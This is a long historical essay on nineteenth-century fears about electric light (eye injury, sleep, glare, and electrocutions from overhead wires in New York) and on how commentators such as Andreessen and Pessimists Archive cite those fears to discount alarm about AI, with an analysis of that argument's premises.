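# Nineteenth-century fears of electric light and their use against fears about AI

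## What people feared from electric light

Electric lighting spread through European and North American cities from the late 1870s, and some of the first people to live with it feared for their eyes, health and sleep. The investor Marc Andreessen, the newspaper-clipping project Pessimists Archive and others now cite such episodes as a reason to discount alarm about artificial intelligence (AI).

### Lamps and currents

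The term "electric light" covered two different kinds of lamp. In the older kind, the arc lamp, two carbon rods almost touch inside a glass globe. Current jumps the gap and heats the rod tips until they give off a violet-white glare. *Friday Night Lights*, Cramer's radio history of one early installation, describes the light as hundreds of times brighter than a gas lamp and painful to look at. Arc lamps were too bright for a parlour, so they were installed over streets and in large halls such as railway stations and factories. London held its first public trial in the autumn of 1878, with twenty lamps along the Thames Embankment. In 1880 a stretch of Broadway in New York got twenty-three.

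In an incandescent lamp, the familiar bulb, current heats a thin filament until it glows. Thomas Edison showed his version to the public at Menlo Park, New Jersey, at the end of 1879, and in 1882 he began supplying 59 customers from a generating station in lower Manhattan. The Marginalian's *The Age of Edison*, an essay on Ernest Freeberg's history of the subject, quotes a newspaper that praised the bulb because it did not flicker, had no odour and used up no air. Complaints from 1878 or 1880 that electric light was ghastly are almost always about arc lamps rather than incandescent ones.

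Arc lamps and household bulbs also ran on different supplies. Arc-lighting companies strung dozens of lamps one after another on a single loop of overhead wire, so the lamps' voltages added up to thousands of volts. Household bulbs used about 100 volts. Edison sold direct current (DC), which flows one way. At household voltage, DC loses so much energy in the wire that his stations could reach customers only within about a mile, as host Jason Feifer explained on the Pessimists Archive podcast. George Westinghouse sold alternating current (AC), which reverses many times a second. A transformer can raise AC to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again at the house, so one station could serve a much wider area. The high-voltage wires in the streets killed people, but that danger was unrelated to looking at the light.

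Householders compared electric light with gas. A gas flame heated the room and consumed its air, and if it went out unnoticed, the escaping gas could kill. Mary Eliza Haweis, whose decorating manual was *The Art of Decoration* (1881), called gas cheap and convenient but "the least healthy" way to light a room, and ruinous to pictures and furniture (Harrison Moore 2020, *Electric Lighting*). She liked wax candles best, and looked forward to electric light because it would brighten a large room without heating it.

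### Eyes

On 2 September 1885 the Erie Dispatch reported a claim by oculists (eye doctors) that using electric light indoors weakened the optic nerve. The clipping survives in the scrapbooks of Edison's laboratory. But an earlier clipping in the scrapbooks, from 1879 or 1880 and headed *The Effect of the Electric Light on the Eyes*, says that electric light helps people to see things at a distance.

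Glare was the more reasonable complaint. Louis Bell, an American electrical engineer, argued in a 1902 handbook that the problem was "intrinsic brilliance", roughly how much light comes off each part of the lamp's surface. A small, bright source dazzles, and past a certain point a brighter one makes it harder to see. Four years later, the new profession of lighting engineers opened its first meeting by declaring that "our eyesight is suffering permanent injury". *Blinded by the Light* (Archibald, 2006) describes how quickly the same engineers dealt with the problem, using shades, diffusing globes and, by 1915, concealed bulbs.

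Some experts, though, thought electric light was easier on the eyes than other light. *Eyesight and Electricity* (1903), a short item in New Zealand's Te Aroha News, acknowledged that people had thought electric light the most harmful kind. It then reported that Russian oculists, who took blinking as a measure of harm, had counted about seven blinks a minute by candlelight, three by gaslight, two in sunlight and only one by electric light. Blinking is a poor measure, since it would make electric light gentler than sunlight, but the item shows that newspaper readers of the time could find experts on either side.

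Much of the Victorian worry about eyesight was unrelated to electricity. The historian Gemma Almond, whose research is summarised in The Conversation, found commentators blaming cheap print, compulsory schooling and town life. *The Morning Post* warned in 1884 that future generations might "grope about the world purblind", meaning half blind. The *Illustrated London News* raised the same prospect for England in 1889, and other papers wrote of "urban myopia". Better medicine was one cause of the alarm, because test charts and spectacles revealed defects that nobody had recorded before, which made eyesight seem to be getting worse. When the ophthalmologist Robert Brudenell Carter studied eyesight in schools for the government, he avoided alarmism and asked for more statistics. Claims like the one in the Erie Dispatch therefore reached readers who already expected modern life to ruin their eyes.

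### Health and sleep

The most quotable religious and medical objection came sixty years before anyone lit a town with electricity, so it doesn't count as a fear of electric light. In 1819 a German newspaper declared that God had decreed that darkness should follow light, and that mortals had no right to turn night into day. It added that street lighting made people ill by tempting them to stay out and catch cold. Feifer's episode on electricity includes the passage, but the lamps in dispute burned oil or gas.

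Objections to electric light included even older worries about lamps and sleep, which Ludtke's *Sleep, disruption, and the ‘nightmare of total illumination’* traces to books of health advice. The physician A. F. M. Willich warned in 1800 against leaving a candle burning in a bedroom, because its light stimulated the brain. Robert Macnish, a Scottish surgeon, complained in 1830 that artificial light was pushing bedtimes later and lengthening the labourer's day.

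The best-known fears about electric light and sleep come from Wabash, Indiana, a farming town of about 3,000 people. The editors of its newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, had seen the inventor Charles Brush's arc lamps in Cleveland and arranged for him to put four on the courthouse dome. The lamps first shone on 31 March 1880. The paper reported that men fell on their knees and that many were "dumb with amazement". Feifer rightly discounts this account, since the editors had organised the show.

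Some residents had doubts before the light was switched on. One writer cited the *Plain Dealer*'s boast that the light would turn night into day and reasoned that, since chickens never sleep in daylight, every fowl in town "will die for lack of sleep". Others wondered whether constant light would exhaust seeds, or make corn grow to twice its size and need saws at harvest. Someone feared that a craze for hunting raccoons at night would drive up the price of dogs.

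It is hard to say how seriously to take this. Feifer presents the chicken passage as a local's letter to the paper, while Cramer gives it with neither author nor date. The writer takes the editors' slogan literally and follows it to a ridiculous end, as a neighbour might to make fun of a boastful newspaper. The corn that needs a saw also reads like a tall story. Farmers may have had real doubts behind the jokes, but the passage is weak evidence that Wabash was frightened. The town also kept its lamps until September 1888, according to its historical marker, the Indiana Sesquicentennial Commission's *First Electrically Lighted City* (1966).

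### Taste

Robert Louis Stevenson's essay "A Plea for Gas Lamps" appeared in 1878, the year of the Embankment trial. Stevenson called the new light "horrible, unearthly, obnoxious to the human eye" and thought it fit only for murders and the corridors of lunatic asylums. He preferred gas lamps, which he called "biddable domestic stars". He was writing about arc lamps in the street, before Edison had shown his bulb.

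Others shared Stevenson's dislike of how electric light looked. On Broadway in 1880, women put up umbrellas against the glare, and one observer said that passers-by looked like ghosts. Indoors, people worried about its effect on complexions, dresses and furniture. Harrison Moore finds that many people, women especially, felt an aesthetic revulsion to electric light, and that gas companies, which were competing with it, promoted a rhetoric of fear about its threat to body and home.

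Stevenson was not typical of London, though. Ludtke cites the scholar Folkert Degenring, who judged such critics "comparatively rare and isolated", and the letters that *The Times* printed from October 1878 support this. Their writers mostly discussed the invention's cost, practicality or promise. In December one of them, who wanted more glare, complained that the opaque globes on the Embankment made the lamps hardly distinguishable from good gaslight.

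### Jokes and private delusions

Some complaints in the archives are plainly satire rather than evidence of public worry. Around 1848, when an electric lamp was tried in Trafalgar Square, "A Gas Contractor" objected in *The Electric Light* that it exposed the square's nymphs at night and attacked the interests of darkness. The letter is a spoof of the gas trade.

In 1890 Harriet Davis and her father James, of Ottery in Devon, asked magistrates for police protection against neighbours who they said were trying to "poison them with the electric light". They said someone was throwing it through the windows night after night into their kettle, saucepans and cups, and that it had made James sick. *The Horror of Electric Lights* (Beach Combing, 2015) reprints the news report, whose writer blamed village youths with a mirror. The family was terrified, possibly in part because of a cruel prank, but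 the reporter introduced the story as one readers would hardly believe, which suggests that the public did not share their fear.

### What an arc or a bulb does to the eye

People had good reason to fear that bare arcs would hurt their eyes. In 1858 the French physician Charcot described two chemists who had worked half a metre from an arc that burned for about twenty minutes in all. They lay awake that night with severe eye irritation, and the next day their faces looked sunburnt. Doctors began reporting the same trouble from the new lamps and electric furnaces in 1881, according to the literature review in *The Pathological Effects of Radiant Energy on the Eye* (Verhoeff, Bell and Walker, 1916).

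The cause is ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is too short for the eye to see. At short enough wavelengths, light breaks up molecules in living cells. The cornea, the clear front of the eye, absorbs most of these rays, so they damage its surface, along with the membrane over the white of the eye. After some painless hours, the eye reddens, waters, becomes sensitive to light and feels gritty. It usually recovers in two or three days. Kindall (1920), in *Effect of Ultra-Violet Rays on the Eye*, described thirty men who watched a demonstration of electric arc welding. A few hours later, seventeen of them went to the doctor, some in such pain that they needed morphine. The only two men who were unaffected had worn thick orange glasses.

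Frederick Verhoeff, an eye surgeon and pathologist at Harvard, and Louis Bell, the engineer who had warned about glare, set out to measure how much exposure does harm. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Salubrity of Electric Light* (1994) records that Bell designed power plants for a living, so he had some stake in the answer. But he and Verhoeff described their experiments in enough detail for readers to judge them.

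They held a rabbit's eye open half a metre from a quartz mercury lamp, chosen because it pours out ultraviolet, and used the other eye for comparison. Six minutes produced the first visible damage to the cornea. Fifteen minutes stripped off its surface layer. At twice the distance the same injury took four times as long, as it should if only the total energy received matters. The lamp delivered about 5,500 ergs of the harmful rays per square centimetre each second, so the threshold comes to

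5,500 × 360 seconds ≈ 2 million ergs, or 0.2 joules, per square centimetre.

The effects of short exposures within a day added up. Over longer periods, the eye could repair itself if the doses were small. One-sixth of the threshold dose on nearly every day for 52 days caused no visible damage, while one-third a day began to cause visible damage after six exposures and eventually left a faint scar. The two men also placed different kinds of glass in front of an arc lamp, each blocking a different range of wavelengths. They found that wavelengths longer than 305 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which include visible light from about 400 nanometres, did not cause the damage.

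This explains why a bulb is harmless where a bare arc is not. A glowing filament is cooler than an arc, and even in the hottest bulbs of 1916 its light faded out at around 300 nanometres, where the injury begins. The glass blocks much of what little remains. Verhoeff and colleagues tested this by keeping an animal's eye 20 centimetres from the filament of a 750-watt bulb. In the first trial, the heat overcame the animal. In the second, they cooled its head with water for the full two hours and found no damage to the eye.

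The oculists of 1885, however, had spoken of the optic nerve, at the back of the eye. So the experimenters also concentrated light from a powerful arc on the retina, with the heat and the short ultraviolet filtered out. They used two monkeys, each already blind in the other eye so that any loss of sight would show. After an hour and a half of exposure, the younger monkey could find its way about within ten minutes and the older one by the next morning. Both went back to catching flies. A woman of fifty who was about to lose an eye to cancer of the eyelid and socket agreed to the same test, for 55 minutes in all. Her sight in that eye had returned to its former level by the next morning. When the surgeon removed the eye, 24 hours after the exposure, the retina looked normal under the microscope.

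Verhoeff and colleagues concluded that commercial lamps were "entirely free of danger under the ordinary conditions of their use". That conclusion has held up well for bulbs, but they were too confident about the retina. In 1976 William Ham and colleagues showed in rhesus monkeys that intense blue light can injure the retina without heating it. A few hours of exposure in a laboratory also cannot show what decades under a lamp would do, as Verhoeff and colleagues partly acknowledged. For long-term exposure they relied on glass blowers, who stare into furnaces for years and get cataracts but no retinal injury that anyone had noted. Still, the exposures in their experiments were far greater than that from a bulb across a room. This makes one story Archibald repeats, of a person blinded within weeks by an unshaded bulb two feet away, hard to believe as told.

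The Belgian doctor Van Lint offered a plausible explanation for why oculists thought otherwise, in a report that the 1916 study quotes. People who worked by electric light came to him with sore or tired eyes and blamed the lamp, but most of them turned out to have a mild infection, long sight, astigmatism, anaemia or fatigue.

### Light at night

The Royal Sanitary Institute in London made the fullest early comparison of how gas and electric light in ordinary rooms affected general health, and the chemist Samuel Rideal reported the results in 1908. The investigators measured breathing, circulation, body temperature, weight, mental fatigue, reaction times and eye function, and judged the differences too small to have "any hygienic significance". The results contradict the idea that electric light was especially unhealthy. They don't show whether bright light in the evening is itself harmful,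 because both groups were exposed to it.

Nobody in the 1880s could have settled that. In 1896 the American psychologists G. T. W. Patrick and J. Allen Gilbert kept volunteers awake for 90 hours and found that their sleepiness still rose and fell in a roughly daily cycle. Franz Halberg coined the word "circadian" for such rhythms only in 1959, and later research identified light as the strongest signal that sets them. Evening light delays the body's clock and suppresses melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, so Willich and Macnish's complaints about candles were closer to the truth than they could have known.

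The strongest recent evidence linking light at night to disease is *Light Exposure at Night and Cardiovascular Disease Incidence*, published by Daniel Windred and colleagues in 2025. Nearly 89,000 British adults wore light sensors on their wrists for a week, and the researchers then followed their medical records for about nine and a half years. The tenth of the group with the brightest nights were 56 per cent more likely to develop heart failure and 47 per cent more likely to have a heart attack than the half with the darkest nights. The link remained after adjusting for exercise, diet, smoking and length of sleep. The study is observational, so part of the link may exist because poor health keeps people up with the lights on, and one week of measurement is weak evidence of someone's light exposure over nine years. But the results fit laboratory findings about the body clock.

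Of the old fears, the one about sleep has held up best, though hardly in the form it took in Wabash, since poultry keepers later lit their henhouses on purpose to get more eggs in winter. Electric light changed working hours more, because it let factory owners run a night shift. Cramer says nobody in Wabash seems to have predicted this. As late as 1926, a British government study of printers recommended brighter lamps to keep the night shift productive and, Ludtke notes, expressed no concern about what night work did to the printers' health. The modern findings are about body clocks and hearts, and they do not support what the oculists of the 1880s said about eyes.

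## The real dangers of shock and fire, and how they were reduced

### How a telegraph wire became lethal

In the late 1880s a telegraph wire in New York could kill a passer-by if it carried current from arc-lighting lines strung nearby, some of which ran at up to 6,000 volts. The telegraph's own current was too weak to kill anyone.

According to an online history of New York City by the City University of New York, the streets filled with wires because hanging them on poles cost much less than burying them, and competing lighting companies rarely shared poles. Telegraph, telephone, alarm and stock-ticker firms added their own lines. About a third of the overhead wires belonged to companies that had gone out of business, so nobody repaired them, and they decayed and shorted out the working lines.

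In June 1888, Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who had once installed arc lamps for a living, explained in a letter to the New York Post how arc-lighting circuits killed people. (The Edison archive misdates the letter to June 1889.) Current flows only around a closed loop, in this case from the station through the arc lamps and back. If the insulation wore through at one point, rain could connect the bare wire to the ground. The lamps stayed lit, so the fault was easy to miss. But if someone standing on damp ground then touched the circuit at another point, current could flow through their body, along the ground and back into the circuit at the bare spot.

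The strength of the shock depended on how many lamps lay between the two points. Each lamp took about 50 volts, so with two lamps between them the victim received about 100 volts, and with forty lamps

40 × 50 volts = 2,000 volts.

A person with wet skin has a resistance of very roughly 1,000 ohms, so 2,000 volts would drive about 2 amperes through the body. A tenth of an ampere can stop the heart from pumping.

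Stray wires carried the danger into other streets. When a telegraph wire dropped across an arc-lighting line and rubbed through the insulation, the whole telegraph wire took on the lighting line's voltage. Brown warned that the victim might be "miles away from an electric lamp".

Lighting companies used underwriters' wire, a painted, cotton-covered wire that fire insurers had approved. Its insulation rubbed through easily. According to Brown, the paint dried out within months, the covering was useless in rain, and men in the trade called the wire "undertaker's wire".

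### The deaths of 1888 and 1889

On 15 April 1888 a fifteen-year-old boy named Streiffer touched a dangling telegraph wire on East Broadway and died at once. A clerk named Witte died in front of 200 Bowery about two weeks later. On 11 May William Murray, a lineman for the Brush company, died at 616 Broadway while cutting a line. The newspapers demanded that the companies bury their wires.

The autumn of 1889 was worse. In a letter to Edison on 22 October, Brown listed six people who had died in New York City in five weeks, among them a fruit seller, a lighting-company superintendent and several linemen. On 9 October, after the first five of these deaths, the city's Board of Electrical Control told the lighting companies to stop using their overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe.

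The sixth death came on 11 October, before the lights went off. John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working above a lunchtime crowd near City Hall, on wires that should have carried only telegraph current. One of them had crossed a high-voltage line many blocks away. The current entered through his bare right hand and left through the steel spikes on his left boot. His body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour while thousands watched. *Terrible Fate* (1889), an account reprinted in the Te Aroha News, quotes his workmate on why he did not climb up to help: "It's no use; he's dead." Nobody established which company's current had killed Feeks.

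The next day Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the removal of all badly insulated electric-light wires. On 14 October the Brush and United States companies shut down, and more than a thousand lamps went out. In *New York City's First Blackout*, Jonnes (2004) quotes a description of the streets that evening as "endless tunnels of gloom".

The state legislature had ordered the wires buried five years before Feeks's death, though popular accounts say that the city's aldermen, some of whom saw him die, were shocked into passing a law requiring this. Van Brunt traces the history in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), the appeal ruling on the mayor's order. An act of 1884 gave the companies until 1 November 1885 to put their wires underground. That proved impossible, and further acts in 1885 and 1887 set up boards to get ducts built. According to CUNY, whenever the city tried to enforce burial,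 businessmen such as Jay Gould of Western Union won injunctions against it. Public anger over Feeks's death enabled the city to enforce the existing policy.

The lighting companies went to court again. A judge barred the city from removing wires where no ducts were ready, unless it first gave the owner written notice and time for repairs. In early November, while the case continued, a horse stepped on a fallen telephone wire that had picked up current from a lighting line. The Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* (1889) reports that the horse "slowly burned to a crisp". The driver and a police sergeant received severe shocks.

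In December the appeal court overturned the injunction. The companies blamed the Board, which they said had refused them permits to make repairs. Van Brunt, the presiding judge, replied that they could have asked a court to compel the Board to issue permits, but had never tried. He held that a wire likely to kill a passer-by was a public nuisance, which an official or any citizen could remove without notice. But the city could take down only as much as safety required, and the companies could sue if it removed more.

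The ruling is also the best evidence that the danger was real. The companies' lawyers admitted that the wires were deadly unless perfectly insulated, even though the companies had good reason to deny it.

City workmen then cut down miles of wire. According to a report that the Otago Daily Times reprinted in February 1890, the Brush company dismissed all of its roughly 500 men, and New Yorkers accepted dark streets rather than live under the wires. The report also wrongly claimed that public electric lighting had "utterly collapsed" in the city.

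### What the casualty figures can show

Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in the United States in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He collected them from newspapers and letters, and in December 1888 he issued a circular asking readers for reports of deaths. His count would have risen as more people wrote to him, even if the danger had stayed the same. He believed that companies concealed accidents and that he had found little more than half of the deaths. But when he blamed Westinghouse's systems for thirty deaths, the magazine *Electrical Engineer* investigated and could attribute at most two to them.

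The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) gives another list, which a New York correspondent said came from official records. It counts 116 deaths in the United States since 1880, including 25 in New York City in the previous two years. Its figures conflict with Brown's, because it counts 44 deaths nationwide in those two years, while Brown counts 42 in 1888 alone and names fifteen more between July and October 1889. The item also cites the opinion of the *Electrician*, a trade journal, that interested parties had deliberately exaggerated the deaths.

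Still, the lists show who died and how. At least five of Brown's fifteen had no connection with the industry: two clerks, two fruit sellers and a child. Most of the others worked for lighting, telephone or telegraph companies. In the newspaper's list, 62 of the 116 deaths came from the "pulsating" current produced by some arc-lighting machines, a rough form of DC that rose and fell in strength but always flowed the same way. More than half the victims on that list therefore died from something other than AC, which suggests that high voltage and bad insulation mattered more than the type of current.

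George Westinghouse, who sold AC, used different figures to play down the danger. He pointed out that street cars and gas lighting had caused 87 deaths in one year, while electricity had caused 5. These figures don't account for how many people were exposed to each danger, and far more people rode street cars and burned gas than used electric light. If fewer than about one-seventeenth as many people were exposed to electricity, it was more dangerous per person.

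The number of people exposed depends on the danger in question. Anyone who walked under the wires ran some risk, and in New York that included a large part of the city, so Westinghouse's comparison is fairer for pedestrians than it first looks. But it is badly misleading for linemen. Two of the Brush company's men, Murray and James Powers, died in 1888 and 1889, which is roughly one death a year in a workforce of about 500. The 87 deaths in Westinghouse's comparison, in a city of about 1.5 million, come to one in 17,000 people. Two deaths are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is very large.

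Brown's rising totals have the same weakness. Westinghouse's company had no AC stations at the start of 1886 and 68 by the end of 1887. With growth that fast, deaths could double each year while each mile of wire became no more dangerous, or somewhat safer.

### Edison against Westinghouse

Three days after Feeks died, the editor of the *North American Review* telegraphed Thomas Edison for a few hundred words on how to avoid the danger, and Edison wrote ten pages. In his letter confirming the exchange, Edison quoted the editor's worry that the public would have "forgotten too much about the circumstances" if the article missed the next issue.

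In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison argued that burying high-voltage wires would make them more dangerous. No insulation lasted, he wrote, and once it failed underground, the current would jump to telephone wires in the same duct and follow them into homes and offices. He compared it to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground, which would not make the factory safe. The only remedy, in his view, was to limit the voltage, as the city already limited the pressure in steam boilers. He wanted to allow DC up to 600 or 700 volts and ban AC.

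Companies used high voltage, he added, only to save money on copper and land. Forty arc lamps on one circuit needed 2,000 volts, while four circuits of ten lamps needed only 500 volts each but two and a half times as much copper. He had a fair point about arc lamps, but the saving was much larger over longer distances. At ten times the voltage, a wire delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy as heat, because the loss depends on the square of the current. A low voltage limit would therefore have kept AC from supplying power over long distances.

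Edison was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at the same voltage. He cited the French physiologist d'Arsonval, who had killed animals with AC at little more than 120 volts, while 420 volts of DC from a battery killed only after the current was repeatedly interrupted. By modern estimates, about 30 milliamperes of AC can cause fatal quivering of the heart, compared with 300 to 500 milliamperes of DC. At 2,000 volts, though, the difference offered little protection, and Edison classed steady DC at that voltage as dangerous to life.

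Edison was wrong about burying the wires. A cable under the pavement cannot fall on a horse or touch a telegraph wire overhead. Even Brown, by then Edison's ally, had written in 1888 that burying the wires would not cure the problem but "would largely diminish the risk". Edison's warning about ducts was partly right, since explosions soon began in New York's new ones, and one threw several tons of pavement into the air. But the suspected cause was a spark igniting gas that had leaked from old mains.

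Westinghouse replied in the same magazine that his transformers brought the voltage inside a house below that of Edison's own system, and that AC had killed nobody at home. Brown had objected that only a thin layer of cotton or silk inside the transformer kept the high voltage out of the house. Elihu Thomson, chief engineer of a rival company that also sold AC, took this risk seriously and did not light homes with AC until he had a safer transformer.

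Edison and Westinghouse both had money at stake. Edison's proposed ban would have removed his company's main competitor. He told readers that the company had bought patents for an AC system and that he had protested. But a letter in his name, dated 30 October 1889, advises that the company needs an AC system modelled as closely as possible on Westinghouse's. Westinghouse complained in a December 1888 letter to the New York Post that Brown's experiments threatened "very extensive vested interests" as well as the public.

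Those experiments were a poor test. At Columbia College in July 1888, Brown gave a dog DC shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of AC. Critics objected that the DC had already weakened the animal, so four days later he killed three more dogs with AC alone. In December, at Edison's laboratory, he killed four calves and a horse with 750 volts of AC, but he tested no animal of that size with DC for comparison.

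Later that month Brown denied in a letter to the New York Times that he had ever worked for Edison. The following March he wrote to Edison that buying AC generators for New York's new electric chair would take $7,000 to $8,000. By May he had thanked Edison for a note that helped him supply Westinghouse machines. In August the New York Sun published letters stolen from Brown's office, which showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 towards the machines. Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, treats the affair as a marketing tactic. Brown's safety rules also favoured Edison, allowing fifty arc lamps on a circuit, or about 2,500 volts, but capping AC at 300 volts.

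A later story that Edison electrocuted an elephant as part of the campaign is false. A Coney Island amusement park electrocuted the elephant, Topsy, in 1903, more than a decade after Edison had left the electricity business, and Feifer notes that Edison had nothing to do with it.

### Fire

Low voltage did not prevent fires. Edison's article describes an accident near Wall Street in which two of his underground conductors touched. At only 110 volts, the current melted the wires, several feet of iron pipe and the paving stones above. Edison told the story to show how much worse 2,000 volts would be. But it also shows that a voltage too low to kill most people who touched the wires could still start a serious fire, because a short circuit lets a very large current flow. Westinghouse had made much the same point in 1888, when he answered Brown with a list of fires caused by DC equipment. In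 January 1890 fire destroyed Edison's first New York station, on Pearl Street.

The fuse, which Edison patented in 1880, dealt with this problem. It is a short piece of metal that melts when too much current flows, cutting the supply before the wires in the wall overheat. It does little against shock, because a household fuse lets several amperes through and a small fraction of an ampere can kill. It could not have saved Feeks either, because arc-lighting machines kept their current nearly constant, so a leak through a person did not produce the surge that melts a fuse. Brown had proposed a device better suited to that danger, which would stop the generator as soon as a second connection to the ground appeared.

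### Burial, insulation and rules

Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines. *The Electric Subways of Paris* (Electrical World, 1889) describes three firms laying cables in cement troughs under a bed of sand. New York gave the work to a single company, which had to rent ducts to every authorised firm on equal terms, as the court explained in *West Side Electric Co. v. Consolidated Telegraph & Electrical Subway Co*. The city enforced the rule even for single customers. In *Dowley v. Schiffer*, a dispute over a lighting contract, a customer had been using electric light for about six weeks when the city cut the connection because it ran overhead without a permit.

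Burying the lines did not make the wiring inside buildings safer. That wiring was mostly the concern of fire insurers, who could refuse to cover a building if it was bad. They issued rules for wiring from the early 1880s, but an early rule could work poorly, and companies that followed the one on underwriters' wire still hung lines that were deadly in the rain. The insurers needed a way to test products before approving them. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer they had sent to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, opened a testing laboratory in the city with their backing, and it became Underwriters Laboratories. By then several conflicting wiring codes were in use around the country, and in 1897 insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies agreed on a single one, the National Electrical Code.

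By contrast, Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, write legally binding safety rules before many people had electric light. Edison cited the Act as a model for New York, where he thought nobody could tell who had the authority to act.

Nobody isolated the effect of any of these measures. Burying a wire removed the danger of it falling on a pedestrian. The effects of better insulation, fuses, testing and the code are harder to separate, because they arrived within a few years of one another while the number of users grew quickly and nobody kept consistent records of deaths. Raw death totals don't show the longer-run effect either. By one common estimate, electric shock now kills about 1,000 Americans a year, more than twenty times Brown's figure for 1888, but almost everyone in the country now uses electricity every day.

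## How the fears are used to answer alarm about AI

### Pessimists Archive

Marc Andreessen and several others who compare alarm about AI with older alarms cite Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that the writer Louis Anslow founded and runs. Its stated purpose is to teach people about the history of technophobia and moral panics, and it recommends old fears as "the best antidote to fear of the new". Anslow also wants readers to recognise "incumbent protectionism", in which established businesses try to keep out a newcomer. In an example from one newsletter, a telecoms trade group tried in 1996 to ban phone calls over the internet as unfair competition. Andreessen, then at the browser company Netscape, answered that he would build such calls into the browser.

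Anslow collects old newspaper articles. A guest essayist in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, had heard of Anslow's site from Andreessen and describes copies of the originals with the "breathless alarmism highlighted in yellow". The project has an openly stated cause, and its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

Recent posts in the Pessimists Archive newsletter often set an old story beside a current one about AI. New York City's move against legal advice from AI prompted a March 2026 post about an earlier New York ban on free legal advice over the radio. An October post covers a computer proof that divided mathematicians in 1976.

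The fullest recent example is Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), sponsored by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. Anslow compares Mythos, an AI model from the company Anthropic that finds security flaws in software, with SATAN, a 1995 program that searched computer networks for weaknesses. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who wrote SATAN, gave it to anyone who wanted it. They expected network administrators to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The security expert Donn Parker predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". A month after the release, he conceded to the Los Angeles Times that this had not happened, but he thought it still would.

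Anslow includes facts that complicate the story. Farmer had courted alarm by naming his program SATAN, hackers defaced the CIA's website the following year, and when Farmer used SATAN to audit thousands of sites, he found flaws that nobody had fixed. Neither Parker's prediction nor much of what Farmer hoped for came true. Anslow plainly dislikes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, and says it leaves Mythos with "the computer gods", a phrase he takes from Farmer. But he ends by asking whether this time is different, and does not answer.

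In *The only AI fear to take seriously*, McBride introduces an interview with Anslow and makes a larger claim for his work, crediting him with a framework that "predicts every tech panic in history". As the title implies, Anslow takes at least one fear about AI seriously. A framework that fits every past panic does little to identify such fears unless it also distinguishes the panics from the warnings that came true.

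### Who makes the comparison

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Andreessen (2023) claims that "every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to automobiles" and on to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He defines a moral panic as a social contagion that convinces people a technology will destroy the world, society, or both. For evidence, he refers readers to Pessimists Archive. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, described the piece the day it was published as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words against "hysterical fear and paranoia". Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the outcome.

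He then concedes that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a moral panic does not show that there is nothing to worry about. People who repeat the comparison often leave this out. He objects that panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern" until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. He spends much of the essay arguing about AI directly, for example that a machine has no goals of its own and so cannot want to kill anyone. He uses the history mainly to explain why so many people disagree with him.

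Others have made the comparison more bluntly. In November 2023 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, praised Pessimists Archive for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations, such as electricity". In the same endorsement, which the Archive displays, he wondered whether warnings of human extinction from AI would one day appear on the site too. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, went further at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024. She said people had once taken "everything from trains to electricity" for the end of the world, and gave this as her reason for not worrying about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

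People were still using the argument in 2026, though often with other examples. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), by the Irish columnist Marie Boran, used newspaper fears of the first electronic computers, "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that consume the living world) and genetically modified food. Boran conceded that something has changed, since the loudest alarms about AI now come from the people building it. Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) called the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings". In November, Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offered history as a helpful guide to AI.

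### The argument in premises

Applied to electric light, the argument runs:

1. Electric light caused a panic.
2. The panic was mistaken.
3. Alarm about AI is of the same kind.
4. So alarm about AI is probably mistaken.

The word "probably" is necessary because one false alarm does not prove the next one false. The argument is that alarms of this kind have usually turned out wrong, which gives a reason to doubt a new one before looking at its details. Electric light is one case among many, and the argument could hold without it, but the example supports the argument only if the first two premises are true.

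People often draw two other conclusions from the same history, and each needs different evidence. One is that resistance to AI will fail. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues this from the examples of the printing press and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Britain employed up to a million people in textiles, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Cheap cloth also stood to benefit far more people than it would harm.

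That explains why the Luddites lost, but they could still be right about what the machines would do to them. Transformer also notes that in the decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. The New Yorkers who wanted the lighting companies' wires underground were also right, and they won. A fear can be correct whether or not the people who hold it get their way. A reader made a similar point under the article: "Not every panic is unfounded simply because it resembles an older one."

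The other conclusion is that regulating AI will do more harm than good. Andreessen argues for it with a theory about reform movements that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted America to ban alcohol and the bootleggers who got rich selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would shut out smaller rivals. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he writes, and his example is the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger.

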